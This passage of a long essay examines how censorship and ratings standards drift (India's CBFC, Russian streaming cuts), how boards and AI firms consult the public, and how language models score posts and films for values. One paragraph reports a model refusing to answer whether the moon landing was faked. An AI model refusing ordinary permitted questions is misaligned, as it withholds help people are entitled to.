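India has much richer data on what a board removes. Bhargava and Matthew (2025) launched CBFC Watch, a searchable archive of censorship decisions on nearly 18,000 films from 2017 to 2025. They scraped the records from the board's website and used a language model, Google's Gemini Flash, to standardize the descriptions of cuts. Deccan Chronicle's *Beyond Satluj* puts the total at more than 100,000 modifications, or over five per film on average.

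An average like this reveals little about strictness, because it gives equal weight to very different modifications. Dataful's *Movie Cuts by CBFC* (2023), an older collection with 144,579 rows, includes an anti-smoking message added to the American drama *Beautiful Boy*. The Hindu, which reviewed over 1,000 changes to more than 300 films from two of the board's nine regional offices, found that the makers of the thriller *Pathaan* had to swap one spy agency for another as a diplomatic precaution.

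Neither collection is enough on its own to measure drift. The older one has gaps in its early decades, and neither includes a score for what the films contained when they reached the board. If the number of cuts rose, the board could have become stricter, or film-makers could have submitted bolder films. The records are better suited to showing which subjects the board objects to and whether different offices object to the same ones.

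Researchers can no longer extend CBFC Watch in the same way, because in June 2025 the board replaced the numbered web addresses of its records with encrypted ones, which stopped automatic downloads (Bhargava and Matthew, *CBFC cuts data*, 2025). The Wire's *Now, Has CBFC Edited Out Its Own Film Cuts* reports that the board blamed technical maintenance, although the rest of its site seemed to work normally. The law requires the board to publish its certifications in the official gazette.

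### Cuts made by a Russian distributor

A board's order identifies who made the decision, but in Russia much of the cutting is done by companies afraid of breaking the law. Mediazona's *75 hours erased* (2026) compared foreign series on Amediateka, a streaming service and the official Russian distributor for HBO and other American studios, with the originals. It gives the number of series as 462, while Meduza's *Nearly half of foreign TV series on Russian streaming service* (2026) gives 472. Mediazona confirmed censorship in 200 of them, amounting to 75 hours. About 57 hours came from deleted fragments, and the rest from whole episodes or series that the service left out because of forbidden content.

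Mediazona had to adjust for playback speed before comparing the versions. American series usually run at 23.976 frames a second and European versions at 25, so an uncut episode is shorter in Russia. This difference shortens all of *Game of Thrones* by almost three hours. An earlier investigation by the news outlet Verstka overlooked it and reported nearly four hours of cuts to the series, when the true figure at the time was 37 minutes. Mediazona then used an algorithm to compare the versions frame by frame and found 11,700 missing fragments longer than three seconds. Journalists watched 9,500 of these and classed 7,300 as censorship. Most of the others were technical differences such as missing credits.

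LGBTQ+ topics accounted for 44 of the 75 hours. Another 12 hours contained political material, including mentions of Vladimir Putin and the war in Ukraine. According to The Moscow Times' Russian service, the company cut about five hours because of drug-related content.

There were probably more changes than the algorithm found, because it ignored very short cuts and comparing pictures cannot detect changes to dialogue. Meduza reports that "he's gay" became "he's different" in translation. According to The Moscow Times, translators were also supposed to turn one of a character's two same-sex parents into an aunt, uncle or friend.

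These cuts are poor evidence of how strictly Russian officials enforce the law. The authorities had cited Amediateka at least six times, four for incorrect age ratings and only two under the ban on "propaganda of nontraditional relationships". The company may have avoided more citations by cutting so much, or it may have cut far more than officials would have demanded. Its records might show which, but it does not even tell subscribers that it has edited a series. Rival services use its translations, so its choices also spread to them.

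Earlier cuts to *The Walking Dead* and its spin-offs suggest that the company went beyond the best-known bans. Mediazona's *Censors versus zombies* (2025) found more than two and a half hours missing, including scenes related to abortion and the Black Lives Matter movement.

Amediateka has also become stricter with material it had already edited. The cuts to *Game of Thrones* grew from 37 minutes to 61 in about two years. The company first removed incest and LGBTQ+ characters, then later cut scenes about suicide. It also edited *The Sopranos* and *True Detective* twice. Not all of this is drift, because the law was changing and some of the later cuts removed scenes the first editors had missed.

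The television network STS removed a joke about Putin from a 2009 episode of its sitcom *Daddy's Daughters*. In the original, a character mentions a man from St Petersburg who liked the Kremlin so much that he stayed for two terms. Meduza's *Russian TV scrubbed a 2009 Putin joke from its website* (2026) reports that the line is missing from the version on the network's site. Meduza's *References to 'temporary Putin'* (2026) reports that STS also cut scenes from another sitcom, *Voroniny*, that compared a family quarrel to war. These cases can be interpreted without a content score because the episodes are the same. The network's idea of what it can safely show must have changed.

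### When a standard should change

Some drift is legitimate. The MPAA asks its raters to judge films as most American parents would, so if parents change their minds, the ratings ought to change without any new rule. Valenti was right that a rating based on the attitudes of 1968 would be of little use to a parent in 2004. But this defence works only if the raters are following public opinion. If the raters have just got used to violence, or want to please the studios, parents are relying on ratings that no longer reflect their views.

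The 2018 experiment gives some reason to worry about this. Parents thought bloodless gun violence was suitable from about 15 if it was justified and about 16 if it was not, both well above 13. Parents who very often went to the cinema gave ages closer to 13, and professional raters probably resemble these parents more than the average parent. But PG-13 only cautions parents, so the gap does not prove the ratings were wrong.

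Standards can legitimately become stricter as well. In 2024 the BBFC raised *Mary Poppins* (1964) from U, its mildest rating, to PG because of discriminatory language. A retired admiral in the film uses an old derogatory name for a people of southern Africa. This was close to the re-rating design described above, except that the examiners knew what they were watching. Since the film was the same, the new rating indicates that the standard had changed. This was mainly an open change of rule, because the BBFC's published guidelines had changed since 1964 and the board revises them after consulting the public.

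The Russian cuts are much harder to defend because viewers cannot find out about them. Mediazona noticed that in 2026 Amediateka began listing the original running times for 50 censored series, although the actual episodes were shorter. This may have been a technical fault, but it made the editing harder to spot.

A board that finds it has drifted can return to its old standard or publish the new one. Publishing is often better, since it lets parents know that a PG-13 from 1990 and one from 2020 mean different things. An AI moderator's verdicts can change overnight when the operator installs a new version of the model, even if the policy prompt stays the same. The operator could check for this by running a set of old posts through both versions.

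### Films that never reach the data

Self-censorship makes all these figures difficult to interpret. When a board becomes stricter, film-makers learn what it will reject and stop submitting it. The number of cuts may then fall, making the board look more tolerant when its influence is greatest. In the model, the films that would have shown a high γ are missing from the sample.

One Indian film-maker told New Lines Magazine, in *The Shrinking Freedom of Indian Cinema*, that film-makers look at each other in private meetings and know instinctively that certain stories "will not see the light of the day". The Insider's *The censorship shelf* reports that the Russian director Alexei German Jr. asked at a State Duma meeting for clearer rules about what was permitted. Neither remark shows how many films people abandoned because of censorship, and a film-maker might blame censorship for a project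 that would have failed anyway.

Other films exist but leave a misleading record. The Leaflet's *Cutting back* reports that the makers of *Empuraan*, a Malayalam film with scenes resembling the 2002 Gujarat riots, made 24 cuts themselves after right-wing leaders attacked it. Someone comparing the two versions could easily blame the board for the cuts. In 2022 the streaming service SonyLIV panicked shortly before releasing the film *Nasir* and voluntarily sent it to the board, according to a source quoted in Janata Weekly's *How a Modi-Era Ecosystem of Official, Unofficial Censorship*. The film then disappeared.

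*Satluj*, a drama about the human rights activist Jaswant Singh Khalra, would also be hard to enter in a table of cuts. The board removed nothing from the finished film, yet most Indians could not legally watch it. The director, Honey Trehan, said it was ready for cinemas by December 2022 but that officials stalled it for nearly four years (Michigan Public, 2026). The board reportedly wanted as many as 127 cuts. The makers refused, and in July 2026 they released the film uncut on the streaming service ZEE5, which stopped showing it in India within 48 hours.

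Researchers can recover some of what is missing. Mediazona could measure the cuts to American series because the originals were made for another market, without Russian law in mind. A Russian series has no such original, although early script drafts would help if the writers kept them and agreed to share them. The closest equivalent on a social network is a post that someone typed but deleted before publishing, and a platform could learn about those posts only by recording text that users chose not to publish.

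## Asking the public what it accepts

A classification board that claims to follow community standards can check whether it does by showing people films and asking how they would rate them. Its members can also be chosen to represent the community. According to Australia's Classification Board, the law requires whoever appoints its members to consider whether they are broadly representative of the country. But a small board can't include every kind of Australian, so the government also pays for surveys and panels.

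### How the British board tests its ratings

The BBFC revises its guidelines every four or five years after consulting the public. For the 2024 edition, it hired the research agency We Are Family, which consulted 12,000 people across the UK in 2023. The BBFC's *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* lists the methods: an online survey, focus groups, film screenings, parties where teenagers watched films with their friends, and an online community for discussing scenes of sexual violence. Participants saw 33 complete films, 28 trailers and 151 clips.

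The researchers were especially interested in material on the border between two ratings, such as 15 and 18. They asked people which rating they would choose and why, as the board's chief executive explains in *Changing with the times* (Austin, 2024). Focusing on borderline material is sensible because almost everyone will agree about the clear cases.

| Content | What participants thought | How the board responded |
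|---|---|---|
| Violence, at any rating | Intense, bloody, sadistic or distressing scenes needed a higher rating | Stricter in borderline cases |
| Sex scenes, between 12A and 15 | Some scenes rated 12A were too long or detailed | Similar scenes more likely to get a 15 |
| Sexual or misogynistic insults at PG | Children might repeat them | Some words now need a 12A |
| Cannabis at 12A | Brief, incidental use was acceptable | More lenient, unless the use is detailed, glamorised or frequent |
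| Solvent misuse | The existing policy was too cautious | More lenient, after expert advice |

Austin calls these changes "relatively minimal". The board treated solvents sensibly, since the public can say what it finds acceptable but may not know whether a scene would teach children to do something dangerous. The cannabis rule requires a value judgement, because an examiner has to decide whether a film glamorises the drug as well as how much of it appears.

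Desperate Living's *The BBFC Doesn't Know What It Is Doing* (2024), a post on a critic's blog, complains of leading questions in the board's consultations and of pressure on panel members to answer "correctly". Group pressure is a risk in a focus group, and a greater one at a teenagers' film party. People who fill in a survey alone avoid this pressure, but they can't explain their answers as fully.

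### Leading questions about anime

In 2025 the BBFC asked the same agency to study sexual content in anime, Japanese-style animation. The agency ran ten online focus groups with 68 people, then surveyed 2,001 people aged 16 and over. Respondents rated ten clips, and the BBFC (2025) reported that their ratings matched its own for nine. This is fairly good evidence that the board's ratings match public opinion, because people judged actual scenes.

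The board gave more prominence to a weaker finding. It announced that 88 per cent of people agreed there was a potential child protection risk if anime "is not age-rated appropriately and consistently". This is hard to disagree with, because a rating that put no child at risk would presumably be appropriate. The fuller version in the board's list of findings also gives a reason to agree, saying that some parents may struggle to tell which anime is meant for children. The answers don't show how large the risk is, or whether the ratings on streaming services are bad.

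The survey also found that 91 per cent thought anime should be rated to the same standard wherever people watch it. This does not show that they wanted the BBFC's standard. The board had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted more streaming services to carry its ratings, and the media regulator Ofcom was drafting a code for video on demand. In June 2026 the BBFC (2026) described the 88 per cent as believing in a "genuine" risk, although the original finding was about a "potential" one.

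The board could have shown people an anime with two ratings, its own and a streaming service's, and asked which they preferred without saying who had given each one. People could have preferred the streaming service's rating.

Campaigners also have an interest in what surveys find. *Time to listen: Why Australian parents need a better media classification system* (Heaselgrave, Couzens and Handsley, 2026) reports a survey of Australian parents conducted on behalf of Children and Media Australia, an advocacy group. The parents may well think they need a better system, but readers should look at the survey questions before relying on the percentages.

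### Australian panels and surveys

Australian researchers have used methods similar to the BBFC's. *Community Standards and Media Content* (2017), a Department of Communications and the Arts report, drew on panels in Sydney, Launceston and Darwin that judged film clips and video games, and on a separate national survey. It found the guidelines "largely aligned with community standards".

When a board asks panels like these to sort films into its existing categories, it learns whether people would apply the rules as it does, but not whether they want those rules. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Researching community standards* made this criticism of earlier panels and favoured a broader survey of attitudes.

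According to the Department of Infrastructure's *Latest research on classification community standards*, a later study by Orima Research found that people were more tolerant of some swear words than the current ratings implied, but less tolerant of discriminatory language. A single question about "bad language" could have missed both changes because they would have partly cancelled each other out.

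Public opinion has also led to more labelling. In a 2022 survey of 2,000 Australians, 84 per cent agreed that films should carry advice about content that could distress some people. The Department of Infrastructure's *Classification Board updates consumer advice* reports that the board then began to mention such content even when it was not the strongest material in the film.

The government proposed bigger changes in the Department of Infrastructure's *Update to modernise and harmonise classification guidelines 2025* (2025). Its researchers tested some of the proposals on 1,020 people, including 218 children, from a panel recruited by random sampling. One proposal would make ratings depend more on evidence of harm and less on morality. Another would stop examiners from treating gay sex scenes as stronger than similar straight ones, which, according to the review, often happens automatically.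 A third would create an advisory council of ordinary community members.

These proposals could conflict. If the council reported that most Australians wanted stricter ratings for gay sex scenes, the board would have to choose between public opinion and the evidence of harm.

### Public rules for AI models

AI companies have run similar exercises to decide how chatbots should behave. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about making AI safe for the public, in a project that OpenAI had agreed to respond to. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization* reports that the participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about specific risks. These are priorities for a company or a government, and a model could not follow them as rules.

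Later in 2023, the same non-profit organisation worked with Anthropic to turn public opinion into training instructions. The method, described by Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, had four steps:

1. **Collecting statements.** A sample of 1,002 US adults voted on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own after voting on 30. They cast 38,252 votes.
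2. **Choosing among them.** The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They kept the most widely supported ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list of principles contained.
3. **Rewriting them.** "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
4. **Training two models.** One model learned from the public's principles and the other from Anthropic's. Everything else about the training was the same.

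About half the ideas appeared on both lists, but the public put more emphasis on impartiality and accessible answers. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories tested, and did equally well at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

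Surprisingly, the public's model was two or three percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion more often. The participants had asked for impartiality, so they may have wanted it to decline. People who help write a moderator's rules may also want it to be fair more than they want it to reflect their views.

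The two models differed only in their principles, so the experiment shows that public input can change a model. It is weaker evidence that the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers could not directly measure how closely it followed each one.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge examples rather than write rules. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible responses to each. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time.

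The figure may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have filled gaps in the rules with what people tend to like. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A value test for films or posts would often cover the same subjects, so the overall agreement rate is not very reassuring for moderation.

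OpenAI used the results to change the Model Spec, not to train a model directly. After an internal review, it adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. It did not check the final proposals with the participants. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

Meta's community forums add a period of discussion. Participants answer a survey, discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, then answer the survey again. This can show what people think after hearing the arguments, although whoever chooses the experts and the reading material may influence the result.

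### How 70 per cent can hide 20 per cent

Suppose a board shows 1,000 people a comedy about a religious minority and asks whether it is acceptable. One in ten respondents belongs to that minority.

| Respondents | Number | Number who approve | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the minority | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Everyone else | 900 | 680 | 76% |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |

If the board reports only the total, the film looks broadly acceptable, even though four in five of the people it depicts object. Even if every member of that minority objected, overall approval would still be 68 per cent.

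The board could report the minority's answers separately, but it needs enough of them for a reliable estimate. If the sample includes 100 members of the minority, a result of 20 per cent among them has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If the minority made up only 2 per cent of the population, an ordinary sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, and the margin would be roughly 18 points. An operator can't safely make up for a small sample by asking a language model how the group would answer, because models often fail to predict what particular communities value.

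Researchers can recruit extra members of small groups. The BBFC did this for a study of racism and discrimination on screen, which had 70 participants in its online sessions. But when analysing the results, the researchers tried to pick out the findings that best reflected "the attitudes of the majority". This fits the board's aim of representing the whole UK, but it partly defeats the purpose of recruiting more people from minorities. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, separated its findings on minorities from those on the general population. Its report *Fighting the tide* (2025) covers online hate against groups such as Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and it planned a second report on the wider adult population.

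Huang and colleagues tried to protect minorities with a formula called group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2) × …

For each statement, the formula multiplies together the estimated shares of each group that agree. A statement that is popular overall can therefore score low if most of one group disagrees. If the minority in the example counted as a group, the comedy would score 0.20 × 0.76, or about 0.15. The lowest-scoring statement included in the public's principles scored 0.723.

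However, the groups in the formula are based on how people vote, not who they are. A computer groups people who vote similarly, and in this experiment it found two groups. Members of a minority who vote like everyone else on most subjects would be spread across both.

If 95 per cent of the other 900 people approved of the comedy and the minority's approval stayed at 20 per cent, overall approval would be 87.5 per cent. With the minority spread evenly across the two groups, the score would be 0.875 × 0.875, or about 0.77, which is high enough to pass. The score would be only 0.19 if the minority counted as its own group. Huang and colleagues could not check whether this happened with racial groups, because the survey company's tools did not let them include race.

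Even with separate figures for each group, someone still has to decide whose opinion should count most. The people a film depicts may be the best judges of whether a portrayal is degrading. But if each group could veto films about itself, a church could block satire of its clergy against the wishes of the 20 per cent of members who approved, who might include the filmmaker.

### Other countries and real films

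A national survey cannot provide a standard for a global platform. The BBFC's *Parents want consistent age ratings online to protect children* reports that 54 per cent of parents were concerned, and 21 per cent angry, that streaming services might use ratings from outside the UK. The BBFC had an interest in this result too, but it is plausible that parents prefer familiar ratings.

Global samples become small once researchers divide them by country. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which leaves an average of around 37 in each of the other 18 countries. All participants also had to read English. A streaming service can accommodate differences between countries by showing each one its own age ratings. This is harder for a social network, where a Brazilian and an Indonesian may be arguing under the same post.

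People can also react to a particular work differently from how they say they would. Someone who tells a survey that films are too violent may still think a brutal war film is suitable for a 15-year-old. Showing people clips helps, but the order matters, because parents in an American experiment became more lenient after watching only a few.

Clips also work less well for value tests than for harm tests. A viewer can tell from two minutes of film whether a scene is frightening, but may need to see the ending to know whether the film presents adultery as acceptable. Showing 33 complete films was therefore worth the extra expense for the BBFC. OpenAI's participants similarly lacked context, because they judged each response without weighing the wider consequences. Someone might reasonably approve of a piece of erotica without considering how a rule allowing it would affect children.

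### Whether the majority should decide

The best argument for using public opinion is that somebody has to choose the values in a value test, and nobody is an expert on whether adultery is acceptable the way a toxicologist is an expert on solvents. If the public doesn't choose, officials, engineers or whoever complains the loudest probably will. The letters New York's Regents received about *The Miracle* came from people who felt strongly enough to write, so a random sample would have been a much better guide to what New Yorkers thought.

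Huang and colleagues also appeal to fairness, arguing that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a process in which everyone had the same chance to speak and vote. In a survey of 2,000 British parents commissioned by the BBFC in 2025, 94 per cent said it was important to consult UK audiences on the standards behind streaming services' age ratings.

The opposing argument is that freedom of expression exists largely to protect what majorities dislike, since popular opinions seldom need protection. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Kingsley*, and Mill had earlier argued that unpopular opinions need protection from social pressure as well as from law. A platform that removed whatever most of its users disliked would exert that social pressure very efficiently.

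The second argument is stronger when the result is a ban, because the majority then decides what everyone else may see. It is much weaker against age advice, which parents can ignore, and has hardly any force against a label. The British and Australian consultations mostly concerned ratings and labels, and public opinion is a reasonable authority for those. They give a platform little support for using a survey to justify deleting posts. Ranking is harder to classify, because a post that the majority dislikes stays online but may reach almost nobody, including people who would have agreed with it.

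## Experiments with AI as a judge of values

After deciding whose values to apply, an operator still has to judge particular posts and films by them. Researchers have built several systems that use language models to do this. The systems' scores can be used to reorder a social media feed in ways that users notice, but they match people's judgments only moderately well, partly because people disagree about which values a post expresses.

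### From a list of values to a verdict

The operator starts by choosing a list of values, which could be a local code, such as Russia's 17 traditional values, or a set drawn from human-rights treaties. Many researchers use a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who looked for values that people in every society would recognise. Its refined version has 19 values, including tradition, humility, achievement and caring. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones tend to conflict.

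Someone then has to define each value and put the definitions in a prompt, or use them to train a model. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, did this for posts on X. They defined tradition, for example, as maintaining and preserving "cultural, family, or religious traditions". They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o all 19 definitions, two posts they had scored by hand, and the post to score. The model rated the post's support for each value from 0 (none) to 6 (strong).

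The next step is to combine the scores. Each user gave every value a weight, w, between −1 and 1, and the system multiplied each score, v, by its weight and added up the results:

post's total = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Suppose a user sets tradition to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. A post that scores 4 for tradition and 2 for wealth gets a total of 3. The system ranks the feed by total, highest first. A system that removes or labels posts also needs a threshold, and moving the threshold can change how many posts are affected even if the definitions stay the same.

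The scale limits what a system can enforce. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues gave a 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradicted it, so an attack on tradition would score the same as a recipe. That works for showing people more of what they like, but it would be useless for enforcing Russia's ban on discrediting traditional values, which would require negative scores for posts that contradict a value.

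Preparing the list also involves decisions that users never see. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) started with 145 values from six published lists. They dropped those that a single post cannot express, such as diversity of content, and those that depended too much on personal taste. They then merged values that often appeared in the same posts, keeping whichever came first, which left 78. They acknowledge that some of the merged values may have been distinct.

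### Feeds ranked by values

*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia et al., 2023) introduced the idea of building a ranking goal from an established measure in social science. The researchers had a language model score posts for eight anti-democratic attitudes drawn from political science, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices.

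*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real feeds. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension and completed a ten-day experiment. After three days without changes, the extension began moving political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. Some participants saw these posts further down their feeds, others saw more of them, and control groups saw no change.

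At the end, people who had seen fewer of the posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who had seen more felt about 2.5 degrees cooler. Both effects are small, and the margin of error around each almost includes zero.

The extension applied a value test, because it ranked posts by the attitudes they expressed. But Piccardi and colleagues also tested a claim of harm, that such posts make people more hostile to their opponents. New York's Regents never tested a claim of harm about adultery. The evidence of harm is not equally strong for all eight attitudes. An exploratory analysis linked three of them to colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and biased judgment of political facts. A platform that wanted a harm test could start with those three.

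Jia, who also worked on this experiment, told Northeastern University that "we didn't remove anything" because of possible concerns about censorship. Participants could still find the posts by scrolling, though 74 per cent said they had not noticed any effect on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part, but a platform that did the same without asking could expect most users not to notice.

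Other researchers have let users choose the values. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed 141 people two versions of their own feed, one in X's usual order and one ranked by a value they held strongly. People picked out the value-ranked feed 76 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100 per cent for power, which only four people were tested on, to 47 per cent for avoiding upsetting people. In a second experiment, 250 people set their own weights for the values. They recognised the resulting feed 73 per cent of the time if they had changed one weight, but only 62 per cent if they had changed more.

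Recognition is a fairly easy test to pass, because a feed can contain noticeably more caring posts even if the model has misjudged many of them. Kolluri and colleagues instead tested whether people benefit from a longer list of values. In their experiment with 257 people, those who could choose from all 78 values expressed what they wanted more precisely than those limited to one of the original lists.

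User choice removes much of the objection to a value test, because nobody imposes the values on the reader. It protects writers less, since a score they cannot see may reduce their readership. Most platforms make money from feeds that keep people engaged, so they would be reluctant to give users full control.

### Scoring the media for peace and freedom

*MAVEN* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese system that scores news and social media posts, including their pictures, on societal values. It uses six dimensions: peace, development, equity, justice, democracy and freedom. These come mainly from the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and later treaties. Experts divided each dimension into 12 indicators, 72 in all, such as "World Peace" and "Tax Equity".

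An item gets a score from −2 to +2 on each dimension and −1, 0 or +1 on each indicator. The prompt explicitly distinguishes what an item depicts from its message. An item that shows a violation of a value but opposes it should get a positive score, so a report condemning torture would count in favour of justice. O'Connor's 1917 list made no such allowance for films that condemned acid attacks.

To test models, Zhao and colleagues built a set of 1,157 items with agreed scores. Three models scored every item three times, and the majority score became the draft. Eight people then checked all the drafts and changed 15.6 per cent of the dimension scores.

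They measured agreement with the final scores using quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (weighted disagreement observed ÷ weighted disagreement expected by chance)

The weight is the square of the distance between two scores. Confusing +1 with +2 counts as 1, while confusing −2 with +2 counts as 16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These are some of the results for models without special training:

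| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-V | 0.70 | 76% |
| GLM-4.5V | 0.69 | 74% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.65 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 0.64 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.24 | 63% |

The last two rows show that exact matches can mislead. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, matched the agreed score more often than GPT-4o but had a much lower kappa. For example, many items have nothing to do with democracy, so a model can match a lot of scores by answering 0 without recognising anything.

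The three models that drafted the scores are also the top three in the table. People left most of the drafts unchanged, which gave these models an advantage over GPT-5, so their lead may not mean much. Zhao and colleagues later had the eight checkers score 600 of the items independently, without seeing the drafts, and the checkers agreed closely (average kappa 0.89). But they had already reviewed the whole set and discussed the difficult cases, so this was not a completely fresh test.

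Zhao and colleagues also trained a very small model on 3,865 other items, which raised its kappa from 0.39 to 0.60. They then had it judge each item in 14 roles, such as judge, diplomat and social worker, and took the majority vote, which raised kappa to 0.62. A model this small takes little enough computing power to run on huge amounts of material.

That would appeal to a censor, and one of the researchers works at a state laboratory at People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper. The affiliation does not show that anyone plans to use MAVEN for censorship, and some of its definitions are quite liberal. Under these definitions, demonstrations should need notice rather than approval, and speech should be free from prior censorship, though "balanced against public order and security". Zhao and colleagues say that MAVEN is not for "ranking, filtering, or sanctioning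 human expression" and warn that someone could use it to suppress dissent. They want a person to review any automated decision with material consequences.

The warning is welcome, but anyone who obtains the system can ignore it. The paper itself presents MAVEN as a way to monitor the media continuously. It also keeps the six scores separate, so users have to decide whether a post that gains on freedom and loses on peace is acceptable.

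### What Reddit communities value

A community can also have values that nobody has written down. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise these values, using 75,000 comments from 15 communities on Reddit, a discussion site where users vote comments up or down. Half the comments were in the top 5 per cent of their community by votes, and the rest were in the bottom 70 per cent.

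The main measure was the chance that a model would rank a randomly chosen popular comment above a randomly chosen unpopular one. Guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4o got the best result from prompting alone, 0.62, when it also saw a description of the community and the comment being replied to. ModernBERT, a much smaller language model trained separately on each community's votes, reached 0.74.

With plain prompts, the models missed over 80 per cent of the comments that communities had valued. GPT-4o tended to reject swearing, short jokes and references that only regulars would understand. It also overrated comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong, which matters in a community like r/AskHistorians. Adding Schwartz's values to the prompt made the models more likely to approve comments, but hardly improved their ability to tell popular comments from unpopular ones.

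Goyal and colleagues also tried ranking comments by how non-toxic they were. This ranking scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A filter that works well as a test for harm may therefore be useless for finding what a community values.

The study has important limits. Votes are a proxy for values, because early or prominent comments get more of them and people copy one another. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and newer models have since overtaken the ones prompted in the study (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini). A stronger model might recognize more of the jokes, but it would still have to guess at customs that the prompt does not mention.

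Training a model on local votes helps, but it is less convenient than writing a policy prompt. It also teaches the model to reproduce the preferences of the community's most active voters.

### Keeping to one criterion

A value test needs a judge that can apply one criterion at a time. If the rule is about marriage, a violent film that respects marriage should pass. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested this ability with three criteria for harmful text: offensive wording, the writer's harmful intention, and usable instructions for causing harm. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged the same texts under each criterion separately.

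The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" expresses a harmful intention but contains no instructions. Llama-3.1-70B, one of the four models, flagged it under both criteria. It also wrongly judged that a question about which piracy websites to avoid contained instructions for piracy.

These mistakes were common. On a set of conversations with chatbots, the models matched the original safe-or-unsafe labels at least 90 per cent of the time. But when the intention and instruction criteria called for different answers, the models got both right in only 6 to 17 per cent of cases. Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right 25 per cent of the time. On the other three sets of texts, the models got both right in 22 to 53 per cent of such cases.

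Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the texts for six features, and fixed rules turned its scores into the answer counted as correct for each criterion. When five people checked 200 examples, their majority view agreed with the key in 82 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the criterion. Some of the key's answers could therefore be wrong, but probably not enough to explain results worse than tossing a coin.

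The study did not test values such as a strong family, but the same weakness could easily affect judgments about them. A model that reacts to a film's swearing and violence might also rate the film's view of marriage lower because of them. An operator could check for this by giving the model two versions of a script that differ only in their swearing and asking about the view of marriage in each.

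### Different models and new versions

Two platforms could use the same policy prompt and still reach different verdicts if they run different models. When Zhao and colleagues compared the three models that drafted their scores, the average kappa between them was only 0.52. All three gave the same score for a dimension 47 per cent of the time. Agreement on the individual indicators was much higher, at 84 per cent, so the models seem to have detected similar features but weighed them differently.

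Individual models were also inconsistent, giving the same dimension score in all three runs only 62 to 71 per cent of the time. A director whose film failed might therefore get a pass by resubmitting it. A majority vote over several runs should reduce this problem, but it multiplies the cost.

Installing a new version of a model can also change the verdicts, and the new version is not always better. In the MAVEN test, GPT-5 agreed with the final scores more closely than GPT-4o did. In the Reddit test, GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt.

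*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that ten models themselves expressed in an abstract questionnaire with those they expressed in response to dilemmas, such as whether a government should use mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. In the dilemmas, all ten models gave more priority to tradition and to the welfare of people close to oneself, and nine gave less to conformity.

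The models also adapted to instructions. The researchers asked them to argue for a value, argue against it, or respond without an assigned side. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support for the value was highest when the model was asked to argue for it and lowest when it was asked to argue against it. Versions from the same company differed in how reliably they followed this pattern. Doubao-Seed-1.6 followed it for all ten values, but the later Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite did so for only seven. For Qwen, the number rose from eight values in Qwen3-Max to ten in Qwen3.7-Max.

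This flexibility is useful to an operator who wants a model to apply a local code that differs from its default judgments. It also means a few words about the model's role could change its verdicts, even if the rule stays the same. None of these studies compared successive versions of a working moderator on the same posts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate judge makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 items, of which 1 per cent break a rule. If its AI judge catches 90 per cent of the violations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else, it will flag 9,000 violations and 49,500 items that break no rule.

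| | Breaks the rule | Does not break it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

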